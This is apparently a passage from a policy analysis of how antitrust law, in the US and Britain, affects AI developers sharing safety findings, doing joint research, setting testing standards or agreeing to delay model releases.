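The U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed antitrust specialists, whom it did not name, and most opposed an exemption. Several thought existing law could already distinguish genuine, narrow cooperation from a cover for collusion. One argued that new technology might soon make any rules Congress enacted obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance. Many who opposed an exemption would still welcome guidance.

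But a law that permits cooperation does little good if companies are afraid to use it. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, suggested that fear of regulators might have been why they didn't test unreleased models.

Chris Meserole, who runs an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, has testified that antitrust concerns had stopped its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model. His testimony appears in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose writers had advised the bill's sponsors through the Law Reform Institute.

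They want an exemption because guidance from enforcers does not bind private claimants. They cite cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014, US agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption the following year. That is the best argument for going beyond guidance, and the September 2026 lawsuit against four AI companies strengthens it.

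Even so, an exemption might change less than its supporters hope. Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also stop the companies from cooperating. For example, if Barlow withholds a warning because it wants Ashby to look bad, an exemption will not make it send one.

Critics say the proposed protection would favour the largest companies. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, argued that it would let "market-dominant" developers set the industry's safety rules, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Gomez competes with these companies, but the danger is still real. Leading developers could agree to delay models when it suited them, or write standards that start-ups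 could not afford to meet.

The bill's supporters can reply that companies would have to prove their good faith and could not use the protection for sharing information to fix prices or divide markets. The bill's weakness is that the Justice Department would have to keep notices of planned delays from the public, so a start-up might never find out about an agreement that harmed it. The British carbon dioxide order, by contrast, required a public register. Any British protection for an AI delay should also require one, but the register should leave out details that would help an attacker.

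Some of the American arguments apply less well in Britain. Developers in Britain can already rely on safety benefits to customers under section 9, which American law may not allow. The US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024, while the CMA still has detailed guidance. A British exclusion order can last only a few weeks, so a minister would not have to write permanent rules for a fast-changing technology.

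The fear of private lawsuits and the danger of sheltering a cartel do carry over. For warnings and research, British developers seem to need clearer guidance more than an exemption. An agreed delay is different, because guidance cannot make it lawful and the developers would find it very hard to prove that it met section 9.

### The least intrusive route for each project

The developers should start with the simplest route that could work for each of their four plans. A prioritisation statement may be enough for warnings, because damages claims over warnings are unlikely to succeed.

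| Project | Where to start | If that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing flaws and test results | Self-assessment for released models, and a prioritisation statement for warnings about unreleased ones. AISI could pass on the warnings. | A new block exemption, once there is evidence that sharing helps customers. |
| Joint safety research | The existing research block exemption, if the companies meet its conditions. | Self-assessment under section 9. |
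| A common testing standard | A voluntary standard from AISI that each company decides separately whether to follow. | A law, if passing the test is to be compulsory. |
| Delaying stronger models | A separate decision by each company. | An exclusion order for a short emergency, or a law for a lasting rule. |

The developers should consider asking for an exclusion order now only for the delay. Suppose AISI finds that the next models from all three companies can take control of hospital equipment, and that the companies need 30 days to fix them. An order could let the companies hold back each model until it passed a new test, for up to 30 days. It could also ban them from discussing prices or later products, and require them to give the minister a copy of their agreement.

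If the order took as long as the one in the carbon dioxide case, it would take effect about two weeks after the 30 days ended. The minister could backdate it, but the companies would have to start the delay without knowing for certain that the order would follow or what it would cover. A standing order like the one for fuel would avoid that problem, because ministers would already have agreed the terms.

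Reynolds's objection to compulsory testing applies only partly here, because an exclusion order permits companies to act but does not force them to. British customers would still get the models later, though, and ministers would have to decide whether the extra safety was worth the delay. If the companies also sold their models in America, they would have to address the risk of being sued there separately.
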